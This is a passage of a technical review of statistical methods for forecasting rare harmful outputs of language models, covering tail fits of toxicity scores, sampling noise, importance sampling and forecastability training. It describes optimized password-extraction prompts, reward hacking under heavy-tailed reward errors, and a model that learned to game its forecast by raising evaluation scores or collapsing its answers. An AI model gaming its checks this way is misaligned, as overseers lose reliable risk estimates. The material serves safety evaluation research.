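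Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the cap on the ratings. The cap clearly explains why the estimated tail index for Mistral-Nemo's top 1% fell from 1.21 to −1.01 when Zhou fitted it on the original scale. A tail index of −1 describes scores spread evenly up to a limit, and 14% of the scores in that top 1% were between 0.9 and 1. Detoxify rated a violent threat, a sports rant and a quoted argument almost the same, between 0.995 and 0.998.

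A cap shortens a tail, so it can't by itself produce a reading of +1. A more likely explanation is that most of the top 5% lies far below the cap. Qwen's ratings averaged about 0.003, and the logit of a rating that small is almost the same as its logarithm. If the logarithm has an exponential tail with scale σ, the rating itself has a power-law tail with ξ = σ. The readings near 1 may therefore mean only that the logits have a scale of about 1. Higher in the tail, the ratings are squeezed against the cap, and the estimate turns negative.

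The same problem occurs without any cap. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analyzed weekly maximum wave heights in the North Sea. They estimated a tail index of −0.12 for the heights and 0.11 for their squares, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure. Both intervals excluded zero, so the heights implied a finite upper bound and the squares implied none. The forecast 100-year wave was 14.7 meters from the heights and 16.3 meters from the squares. Wadsworth and colleagues also prove that taking a power of the data leaves the limiting tail index unchanged when it is zero or negative, but the two estimates differ because real samples never reach that limit.

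Elicitation scores also avoid the cap, but the choice of scale still matters. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the one-in-1,000 query has one of 0.01. Extending a straight line through those two points to the one-in-a-million query gives a forecast of 0.91 in logits and 0.26 in ψ, even though both scales are unbounded and rank the queries identically. Zhou argues only that logits made the fits acceptable for these ratings, not that they are the best choice. A developer can run back-tests on both scales and treat a large gap between the forecasts as a warning, although forecasts that agree within the held-out data may still diverge beyond it.

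Even on the logit scale, the top 1% was the only one of the five tail fractions, which ranged from 5% to 1%, that passed the fit test for all four models. It had the fewest exceedances, so the test was least able to detect a poor fit there.

A second kind of score failed for a different reason. Zhou rated the same continuations by their average token surprise under Qwen2.5-3B, a score with no upper limit. The fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at tail fractions of 5%, 3% and 1%. The highest-scoring text included program code, website boilerplate and leftover end-of-text markers, so a single curve had to fit several unrelated kinds of text, and rescaling the scores would not separate them.

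### One positive result in five thresholds

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at each of the five tail fractions. At 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every requirement for a positive result except stability, which Zhou had not yet tested. Their tail indices differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair produced a positive result at the other four fractions. An analyst who reported only the top 3% could have published a difference between the two models.

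Trying several thresholds raises the chance of a false positive even when the analyst has no particular result in mind. Suppose two models have identical generalized Pareto tails, and an analyst applies an ordinary 5% test at all five tail fractions. The tests share data, so their errors are correlated, but the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers analyze the accumulating results five times. Zhou's criterion of non-overlapping intervals is stricter than an ordinary test, so it produces fewer false positives, but trying several thresholds still makes them more likely.

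Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's estimate was unstable, and wrote that it changed by more than 0.05 at both neighboring fractions, 5% and 1%. The published estimates support only part of this, because Qwen's tail index changed by just 0.012 between 3% and 1%, from 0.008 to −0.004. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply a change of about 0.03, which is also below 0.05. If the pair failed the stability requirement, it must have failed because of the estimates at 5%, where the fit includes more ordinary answers.

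The difference at 3% may partly reflect a small real difference between the models. With 900 exceedances per model, 0.139 is about three standard errors. The pair also differed in the same direction at 1%, by 0.095, although those 300 exceedances are a subset of the 900. The stability requirement shows that the estimate depends on the threshold, which is a good reason not to publish it, but it doesn't show that the tails are the same.

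Zhou recommends reporting the estimate and its interval across a range of thresholds. A developer can apply this to a forecast of deployment risk by fixing the rule for choosing k before seeing the scores, then also reporting the forecasts at several other values of k. Otherwise, the developer can keep trying values until one gives a reassuring forecast.

### The final comparison against the protocol's own rules

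Zhou had planned to report results for the top 5% on the original scale. After problems with that analysis, Zhou moved the main comparison to the top 1% on the logit scale, and acknowledges choosing this threshold afterwards.

The top 1% of 30,000 ratings is 300 exceedances, below the protocol's minimum of 500. At that tail fraction, 500 exceedances would require 50,000 prompts per model, and 1,570 would require 157,000. The stability requirement also can't apply in full at the top 1%, because raising the threshold by two percentage points would give a tail fraction of −1%. Zhou nevertheless describes this threshold as meeting the stability requirement.

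Only one of the six pairs, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had averages and worst tenths similar enough for the comparison. Doubling the tolerances admitted two more pairs and halving them admitted none, but no pair passed in either case. The eligible pair's tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. The standard error formula gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.06 to 0.25, so the data are consistent with identical tails but also with a difference well over twice the minimum.

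The protocol's criteria are also harder to satisfy than the sample-size formula suggests. Zhou simulated pairs of generalized Pareto samples with known differences, using 80 trials for each combination of difference and sample size. With identical tails, the criteria gave a false positive in at most 4% of trials. When the true difference was 0.10, they detected it only about 46% of the time, even with large samples. This is mostly by design, because the criteria require an estimated difference of at least 0.10, and about half of the estimates will fall below that when the true difference is 0.10. With 1,500 exceedances, the criteria detected a difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials.

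Detection is far less likely at 300 exceedances, where the intervals separate only if the observed difference is at least roughly 0.22. In the final comparison, a true difference of 0.10, the smallest Zhou considered worth reporting, would produce an observed difference that large only about 6% of the time. Zhou appropriately concludes only that the study detected no difference above that minimum in the one comparable pair.

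On real data, the protocol has so far only rejected claims. The simulations tested the final criteria, but they could not test the requirements on fit or stability because they drew from exact generalized Pareto distributions. Zhou argues that changing the scale and threshold made this negative result more conservative, but warns that the same sequence of reasonable-looking changes could turn a near miss into a positive result.

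For a developer with 1,000 scores, the protocol is more useful as a list of errors to look for than as a set of limits to meet. A minimum of 500 exceedances would require fitting the top half of the scores, including those from ordinary queries that the threshold should exclude. Reaching 500 with a tail fraction of 5% would take 10,000 queries.

### Estimating the tails of reward models

Tail shape also matters for the reward models used in training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward without giving better answers, even if its behavior stays very close to the original model's. Training penalties are usually meant to keep it that close.

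To see whether real rewards have such tails, Kwa and colleagues drew Hill plots for two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. For 30,000 strings of random tokens, Starling's plot appeared to settle near 0.20 in one part and fluctuated in another. For 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the plot never settled, and the rewards looked roughly normal. The researchers concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails but noted that the random-token case was ambiguous.

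Hill's estimator is poorly suited to this question. Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail as one that falls more slowly than any exponential. A lognormal tail meets that definition even though its tail index, ξ, is zero, so even a perfect estimate of ξ would not always show whether a tail is heavy. Hill's estimate also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If the top rewards are typically 1.22 and the threshold is 1, the estimate is about 0.2, but adding 9 to every reward reduces it to about 0.02.

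Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues. To test their methods for heavy tails, Zhang's team had to construct such tails, for example with a power transformation that changed the tail but kept the ranking of the answers.

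*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies Hill's estimator separately to each prompt. The method samples N answers, scales their rewards to a maximum of 1 and uses the top k rewards, where k is about √N, to decide how strongly to favor the highest-scoring answers. The standard error is about 18% of the estimate with 1,024 answers (k = 32) and about 38% with 50 answers (k = 7). Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that estimates from fewer than 50 answers can be very noisy. They call a tail heavy when many rewards lie close to the maximum. Such a tail has a negative ξ in the generalized Pareto formula, so Zhou's method would classify a tail that is "heavier" in their sense as more strongly bounded.

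In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict where limiting N would improve best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. They used the ranking of rewards instead of their size. Their measure checked whether the top-ranked answers were better than average, and it separated the cases where a limit helped from the others with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the highest rewards had an AUC of 0.36, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.59, so it was no better than chance.

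A measure based on ranks gives the same result on every scale, so it avoids the problem that caused the false readings in the toxicity fits. But it requires correct labels for the answers, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating an improving trend beyond the number of answers sampled. Forecasting worst-query risk requires choosing a scale, because the forecast has to predict how high the score will be beyond the observed queries.

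## Scores estimated by sampling each query repeatedly

Zhou rated one answer per prompt, and Anthropic computed most of its elicitation probabilities exactly. For most kinds of misbehavior, a developer has to estimate p from sampled answers, which a judge (usually another language model) marks as failures or not. With s answers, the relative standard error of the observed failure rate is about 1/√(sp), where sp is the expected number of failures. A query with p = 0.001 needs about 10,000 answers for a relative standard error of 32%, so an evaluation of 1,000 such queries would need ten million answers.

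### Ten thousand queries with the same risk

Suppose that 10,000 queries all have p = 0.001 and a developer samples 100 answers to each. Even a perfectly safe model could have this p on every query if the judge wrongly flagged one answer in a thousand.

| Failures in 100 answers | Expected number of queries | Estimated p | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,048 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 1 | 906 | 0.01 | −1.53 |
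| 2 | 45 | 0.02 | −1.36 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.03 | −1.25 |

About 46 queries show two or more failures, and one or two of those show three. The ten highest estimates are therefore 20 to 30 times the true probability. Most of the ten are tied, and about 36 other queries have the same estimate as the tenth. With 1,000 answers per query, ten times as many, the ten highest estimates would still be five to seven times the true probability.

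If one query shows three failures and nine show two, the Gumbel-tail line has a slope of −15.3 and forecasts an elicitation probability of 0.07 for the one-in-a-million query. If two queries show three failures, the forecast is 0.09. The true value is 0.001 at every deployment size. The line starts too high because the analyst selected counts that were high by chance, and it rises because the fit contains only counts of two and three. In about 22% of such evaluations, no query shows three failures, so all ten scores are usually identical and the line has no slope.

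Estimates of zero cause the opposite problem when queries differ. In the forecast worked by hand, the ten highest elicitation probabilities ranged from 7% down to 0.25%. With 100 answers each, about four of those ten queries would show no failure. A zero has no finite score, so those queries would drop out of the fit, and queries with lower probabilities that happened to show a failure would replace them.

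### Anthropic's test with sampled answers

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key word for the substance. They kept only substances for which every query in a preliminary sample of 100 had an elicitation probability below 0.5. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and raised this to 500 answers per query where fewer than ten queries had produced any failure.

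Forecasts of worst-query risk from 100 to 1,000 queries had an average absolute log error of 0.172 (a factor of 1.5) in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. Using the highest fraction in the evaluation as the forecast gave errors of 0.47 and 0.29, so the line predicted much of the growth in risk. The log-normal baseline could not run because too many queries had no failures.

The forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where a deployment query had an estimated probability above 0.5 but no evaluation query did. This figure doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because it leaves out cases where no deployment query exceeded 0.5.

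The experiment also could not reveal the inflation in the example above, because the deployment probabilities came from the same kind of sampling. Suppose a developer evaluates 1,000 of the identical queries and holds out the other 9,000. If five evaluation queries fail twice each and the next five fail once each, the line forecasts 0.086 for the worst of the 9,000. The highest fraction among those 9,000 will usually be 0.03, so the forecast would look about three times too high when it is 86 times too high. Sampling noise probably mattered less in Anthropic's experiment, because the worst queries failed often. At p = 0.3, the standard error from 100 answers is only 0.046.

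### Fresh answers for the top queries

To correct inflated top scores, the developer can sample the selected queries again and use only the new answers. In the example, the developer could draw 1,000 new answers for each of the 46 queries with two or more failures. This adds 46,000 answers to the original million, and the new estimates average 0.001, the correct value. Pooling the old answers with the new ones would raise the average to 0.0028. Choosing the ten highest of the new estimates would also inflate the scores again, since those ten would have two to four failures each. The developer should therefore choose the queries before drawing the answers that determine their scores.

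*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a check of this type. For each harmful query, the researchers estimated the risk of 25 rewordings and picked the worst, which can inflate the estimate in the same way. They then drew 100 new answers for a subset of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the worst rewordings, compared with 11% of the original queries, so the difference was largely real.

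A dangerous query that shows no failures in the first round won't be sampled again, so the first round must be large enough to find the queries that belong in the fit. With 1,000 answers per query, the first round would miss at least one of the ten queries in the forecast worked by hand about 15% of the time. In the hypothetical model behind that forecast, about 22 of the 1,000 queries would show any failure. Giving those 22 another 4,000 answers each would bring the total to about 1.1 million answers, compared with four million if every query got 4,000. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest reducing the number of answers by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to end up among the highest scores.

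### More queries or more answers

Once each query in the fit has about ten expected failures, further answers are nearly worthless for the forecast. The sampling error of a score is approximately

1/(√(sp) × (−log p))

For p = 0.0025 and ten expected failures, the sampling error in the score is 0.05, compared with the tail's scale of 0.3, and it raises the standard error of the forecast by less than 2%. Doubling the number of queries at the same tail fraction doubles k and cuts the standard error by 29%. A developer should therefore sample enough answers per query to get roughly ten failures on the k-th highest query, and use the remaining samples on new queries.

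Another reason to prefer more queries is that rewording a query can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In the same paper, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million for one query to 0.19 for its worst rewording. Even a very precise estimate for the original wording would not have revealed this difference.

### Fitting the counts instead of the fractions

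An analyst can also model the sampling noise directly, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the queries' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They also assume that each query's number of failures is binomial given its probability. The analyst chooses the α and β that make all the observed counts most likely. A zero then counts as evidence of a low probability, and ties need no special treatment. Fitting a beta distribution to the raw fractions would treat each fraction as exact, so sampling noise would be counted as real differences between queries.

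For the 10,000 identical queries, the counts have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1, as binomial noise alone would produce. A beta-binomial fit would show almost no spread in the underlying probabilities. A developer can compare the observed variance with the variance expected from binomial noise before fitting any tail.

Feng and colleagues use the model to forecast the share of queries that fail at least once in N attempts. If the share after s attempts is known, the forecast is

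1 − (1 − share after s) × (s/N)^α

If 70% of queries have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 88% will have failed within 1,000. When the method used 100 attempts to predict the share of queries that would fail within 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

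In a simulation with 159 queries, 50 attempts per query gave almost the same precision as 1,000. But the average failure probability in that simulation was 9%, and rarer failures would need far more attempts. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so adding queries is again the better choice once each has enough attempts.

This forecast extrapolates to more attempts per query, while worst-query risk depends on the number of queries. The forecast also relies on α, which describes the queries that take the most attempts to produce misbehavior. The worst query is at the opposite end of the distribution, where ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of a beta curve fitted to every query. The log-normal baseline failed for that reason. An analyst could keep the binomial part of the model to account for sampling noise and replace the beta curve with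 an exponential tail above a threshold, so that ordinary queries don't determine the tail.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by drawing answers from a different model, called the proposal, in which failures are common. The analyst then weights each failure by

w = (answer's probability under the tested model) / (its probability under the proposal)

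and divides the sum of the weights by the number of answers drawn. The result is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the tested model can.

Suppose a query fails once in 10,000 answers under the tested model and once in five under the proposal. If the proposal makes every failure 2,000 times more likely, each failure gets a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 answers sampled from the proposal, about 100 fail, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0001, with a relative error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers for the same precision.

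Wu and Hilton (2024) brought the technique to this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They varied the inputs rather than the answers, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token, using gradients and a random search to find such inputs more often.

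*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the answers. The researchers shifted the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then mixed the altered model with the original to keep the importance weights stable. On 313 harmful queries and five open models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. It could estimate probabilities near 0.0001 from 500 answers.

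That saving is far below the 2,500-fold saving in the ideal example, mainly because real weights are very uneven. If the tested model tends to fail in a way that the proposal rarely does, those failures have very large weights but seldom appear in the sample. Most estimates will then be too low, though the observed weights may look stable. The paper also reports some probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 ordinary answers cannot confirm.

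Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, the appearance of chosen words in the output, so that they could check their estimates against accurate rates calculated from the model's token probabilities. They trained the proposal by adjusting the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For single words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in the small model GPT-2, the method needed over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling on average, including training.

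The training makes the method inefficient for more common events. For a three-word sequence that appeared in 0.26% of outputs, it used about 59 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. In these tests, the method began to use less compute than ordinary sampling at an event rate somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000.

With 128 answers after training, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were off by a factor of about 15 or less. This is accurate enough for many forecasts because the elicitation score compresses small probabilities. At p = 10⁻⁸, an overestimate by a factor of 15 raises the score by only 0.16, about as much as doubling the probability does at p = 0.01.

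### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model, but it needs no weights. Before choosing each token, a language model assigns every possible token a number called a logit. The method blends the two models' logits, with α now standing for the tested model's share, so α = 0 gives the less safe model and α = 1 gives the tested one. The analyst measures the failure rate at several values of α where failures are still common. Below a rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so the analyst extends that line to α = 1.

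In an experiment on the model Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and it also beat importance sampling. The experiment used harmful prompts that had produced no failure in 100 answers. It measured how well each method separated the prompts that failed at least once in 100,000 answers from those that never did. The 30-fold reduction therefore applies to ranking queries. Ranking would help a developer choose which queries to sample again, but a tail fit also needs accurate probabilities.

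The straight line is an empirical pattern, and it may not hold if the two models misbehave differently. Suppose the tested model fails in one way once in 100,000 answers and in another way once in a million, while the less safe model fails only in the second way. The extrapolation would reflect only the second kind of failure and estimate a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

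### Following a score toward rarer answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) present a general framework for defining rare events, estimating their probability and studying examples of them. They first give each answer a numerical score. Their sampler then cuts an existing answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors extreme scores. They repeat this, favoring extreme scores more strongly each time, then combine the samples and reweight them to recover the original probabilities.

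*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested its framework on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring how hard the model's text was to read and how probable it was. The method reached far rarer outputs than direct sampling with about the same number of generated tokens. According to the paper's lay summary, eight million generations were enough to study properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

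No independent measurement confirms the rarest of those estimates, and some changed by almost their full size when Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs. The sampler also needs a score that changes gradually as an answer gets closer to the event. Yang and colleagues tried the sampler on their word events, which are all or nothing, and recorded no hits below a probability of about one in 100,000. Many kinds of misbehavior are also all or nothing, so a developer would first need a score that measures partial progress toward them.

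### Checking an extrapolated quantile

A direct estimate gives one query's elicitation probability, while an extrapolated quantile concerns how many queries have a probability that high. The simplest way to check whether sampling noise distorted the forecast is to recompute the top k scores with importance sampling or fresh answers and refit the line. If the forecast changes a lot, noise had distorted it.

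A stronger check needs new queries. The forecast worked by hand gave an elicitation probability of 0.31 for the one-in-10,000 query. If that were right, 30,000 new queries would contain about three above 0.31. With ten answers per query, about 98% or more of such queries would fail at least once, and the developer could then estimate the probability of each query that failed. If the forecast were correct, the developer would find none above 0.31 only about 5% of the time. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the deployment size, so this check cannot be done for a deployment of a billion queries.

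Some methods estimate the share of dangerous queries without drawing so many. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those with the most severe responses. They generate variations of these prompts, keep the most severe again, and multiply the shares that pass each stage. If 10% of prompts passed each of four stages, the estimate would be one in 10,000. The method needs only the model's responses, and it estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities don't estimate how common the behavior is in deployment. Such an estimate could test an extrapolation only on the same artificial prompts.

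None of these checks covers kinds of queries that the developer never samples. They also use the same judge as the original forecast, so any harmful answers the judge misses would make both numbers too low.

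## A failure mode missing from the evaluation set: the password game and the gridworld

A deployment may contain a rare kind of query that the evaluation lacks, such as prompts with an unusual string of characters that disables the model's refusals. Schwarzer and Niekum call the resulting error the occupancy term, and no choice of k removes it. They studied it in two artificial settings where they controlled how common the missing kind of query was, then tried to reduce the error by changing the model instead of the forecasting method.

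### The probability of missing a mode

Suppose that a share ε of all queries belongs to a rare high-risk kind, or mode. If F₀ is the distribution of ordinary scores and F₁ the distribution of scores in the mode, the scores as a whole follow the mixture

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εF₁

The evaluation misses the mode with probability (1 − ε)^m, and the deployment contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For independent samples, the probability of a hidden failure mode is therefore

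(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

In the gridworld experiment, ε is 0.00154, m is 96 and n is 1,920. The evaluation contains no examples of the mode with probability 0.863, and the deployment contains at least one with probability 0.948, so the mode is absent from the evaluation but present in the deployment about 82% of the time. On average, the evaluation contains 0.15 examples and the deployment about three.

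The next table applies the formula to 1,000 evaluation queries and a million in deployment.

| Frequency of the mode | Expected in evaluation | Expected in deployment | Probability that it is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004% |

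The larger the ratio R, the wider the range of frequencies at which a mode is almost certain to be hidden.

### Absent, scarce and plentiful examples

In the hypothetical model with σ = 0.3, the one-in-100,000 query has an elicitation probability of 0.46. Suppose we add a mode that makes up one in 20,000 queries, and its queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.95. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including none from this mode, while a deployment of 100,000 queries includes about five.

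When the evaluation misses the mode, the scores look the same as before. A Hill plot is still flat on average up to k = 100, and any k in that range gives a forecast near 0.46, apart from noise. The least-squares line with k = 10 overshoots to about 0.66, which is still far below 0.95. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* described how a missing mode offsets the method's built-in upward bias, and here it more than offsets it.

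Schwarzer and Niekum write the error as the ordinary forecast error minus an occupancy term, the amount by which the highest rare score exceeds the highest ordinary one. In the example, this term is about 2.5 on the elicitation-score scale, or more than eight times σ. Using more scores, changing the plotting positions or fitting a generalized Pareto distribution can change the ordinary error but not the occupancy term, which back-tests can't detect.

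About 5% of evaluations contain exactly one example from the mode. If we add that example's score to the ten from the forecast worked by hand and drop the lowest, the line's prediction for queries above 0.5 changes from one in 42,000 to one in 400. The true frequency, including the mode, is about one in 17,500, so a single example turns an underestimate into an overestimate by a factor of more than 40. When mε is close to 1, about 37% of evaluations contain no example, 37% contain one and the rest contain more, so the forecast depends heavily on luck. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts can be sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

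Once mε is much larger than k, all the fitted scores usually come from the mode, and the forecast describes the mode's tail. With 400,000 evaluation queries, the example above would contain about 20 scores from the mode. Using k = 10 would then fit only the mode, while k = 100 would mix those 20 scores with about 80 ordinary ones. The choice of k therefore matters again, and the analyst may see a gap in the ranked scores that shows where the mode begins.

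### The password game

In the password game, a language model receives a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each user prompt is an attempt to extract the password. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model's next token is the password, which Schwarzer and Niekum could compute exactly. They used the game in place of Anthropic's tests on hazardous substances, which they could not have reproduced without releasing potentially dangerous material.

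The password game used 40 passwords, 33 for training and seven held out. Most prompts came from four families of moderately difficult attacks. The rare mode, 0.32% of the total, consisted of prompts that an automatic search had optimized against the original model.

Each held-out password had 935 test prompts, including three optimized ones. A random split put 44 in the evaluation and the other 891 in the deployment. The failure mode is hidden when all three optimized prompts fall in the deployment, which happens about 87% of the time. The formula for independent samples would give 82%, but it doesn't apply here because the deployment contains every prompt that the evaluation leaves out.

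### The gridworld

In the gridworld, a small neural network, not a language model, controls an agent that has ten moves to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for entering a trap and loses 0.01 points for each step. The agent can see the whole layout, including any traps.

The risk score is the agent's expected regret, which is the best possible return on a layout minus the agent's expected return. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated it exactly for every layout. Common layouts contain no traps. The rare mode consists of layouts with a trap density of 75%, which make up 80 of the 52,000 layouts in each collection.

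An agent can perform well on open layouts without learning to avoid traps, so its scores on common layouts are little help in predicting its behavior on rare ones. In both settings, the experimenters chose the frequencies so that the original forecast would usually be too low. The experiments test a remedy for hidden modes but do not estimate how often real evaluations have them.

### Training a model to have a predictable tail

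If the scores on common queries carry no information about the rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common queries can predict the worst case. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that the straight line would become more accurate. They call this forecastability training, and each step works as follows:

1. Split a large set of queries at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
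2. Fit the line to the ten highest evaluation scores, and use it to forecast the highest deployment scores.
3. Square the forecast errors and combine them, giving each tenfold increase in deployment size equal weight.
4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the combined error, with a penalty for changing its normal behavior.

The random split has to change at every step. With a fixed split, the model learned to raise the scores of particular evaluation queries, which improved the forecast only for that split.

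When a forecast is too low, training can correct it by making the model less risky on the deployment queries or riskier on the evaluation queries. The second is dangerous, so the researchers blocked it with an improving-only mask, which ignores a score's contribution to the update unless that contribution would lower the score. Whether lowering an evaluation score helps depends on how it moves the fitted line.

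They tested the mask with an early version of the training. Without the mask, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on held-out prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the mask, the highest leak probability fell to about three in a trillion, but the forecast error rose to 6.36. The final version kept the mask, drew new splits and trained for longer, and both the risk and the forecast error fell. The mask does not guarantee that every query becomes safer. All queries share the same weights, so an update that lowers one score can raise another.

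The mask also directs training toward hidden failure modes. In random splits where the deployment contained a very dangerous optimized prompt but the ten highest-scoring evaluation prompts did not include one, the mask allowed training to lower the worst such prompt's score 98% of the time. When the top ten already included one, it allowed this 3.5% of the time.

### Sixtyfold on the small model, 1.44-fold on the large one

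Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with two simpler ones. Direct risk minimization is ordinary fine-tuning that lowers every risk score (or raises the agent's return) without regard to the forecast. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged, multiplies the forecast by one constant and adds another, with both constants estimated from the training sets. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error on held-out sets.

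| Method | Password game, 0.6 billion parameters | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | under 6 | 6 |
| Direct risk minimization | under 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk minimization and recalibration | under 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and recalibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the average squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.070 squared orders of magnitude, a 44-fold reduction. The figure of 60 is higher because it averages the improvement over ten separate runs, which gives more influence to runs with a very small final error. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before training and 1.8 afterward.

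Recalibration can correct an error that is similar for every password, but it can't distinguish two passwords whose ordinary prompts give the same forecast and whose optimized prompts differ in danger. Direct risk minimization can lower the rare scores but widen the gap by lowering the ordinary ones more. In the gridworld, it did as well as forecastability training until the researchers added recalibration, so an ordinary safety method may sometimes be enough.

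The large improvement in the password game has limited practical value by itself. Forecastability training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and direct risk minimization did about the same. At that level, a developer would hardly care whether a forecast was off by a factor of 2 or 50. The advantage of forecastability training was that it damaged the model less. Models trained this way answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while those trained with direct risk minimization answered zero to nine normally.

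On a model with 8 billion parameters, the first run reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44. One reason is that failures were no longer rare. For 16 of 21 combinations of training run and password, the original model had a prompt with a leak probability of at least 0.99. Many evaluation sets probably also contained near-certain leaks, so the original forecast error was already small. The training was also too short, and longer or faster training raised the factor to between 6 and 34.

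The researchers then wrote a stricter system prompt and generated new attacks against it, so that failures became rare again. The average improvement was at least 131-fold at all four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But the three runs at 8 billion gave improvements of 6-, 162- and 224-fold, and the average depended on which saved version of each model they used, dropping to about 30-fold with the final versions.

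These factors also depend on a weak starting forecast. On the original 4-billion-parameter model, always forecasting a leak probability near 1 would have had a squared error of 0.009, far better than the line's 0.113 after training. The same constant forecast failed badly at 1.7 billion parameters, where the worst prompts often did not cause a leak. A developer should therefore compare the absolute error with that of a constant forecast before relying on an improvement factor.

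### Evidence from a model trained on its own forecast

A forecast normally provides evidence because nobody adjusted the model to agree with it. Forecastability training does adjust the model this way, so a forecast is no longer independent evidence when it uses the same score and kinds of query as the training. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety, and they ran several checks that the training had not used.

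They tested five other forecasting methods, including different values of k and a generalized Pareto fit. With the stricter system prompt, training reduced these methods' squared errors by factors of 153 to 632 at two model sizes, so the improvement did not depend on using ten scores and one set of plotting positions. But all five methods used the same risk score, so testing them could not reveal a flaw in the score itself.

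The score covered only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. The researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from each 4-billion-parameter model and searched them for the password. The original model leaked it in 388 answers, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. This is good evidence that the trained model had not learned to reveal the password later, but the answers came from only 2,016 prompts, and a text search could miss a translated or encoded version.

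A forecast can also improve for the wrong reason. In another set of runs, the researchers trained models on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability of an offensive first word as the risk score. The forecast improved in all 12 runs, but the models' answers had collapsed, often into strings of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behavior missed this because it measured the first token of the model's hidden reasoning, which had changed little. Training had done the damage at the first token of the visible answer, which the risk score measured. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence that their method works on natural prompts.

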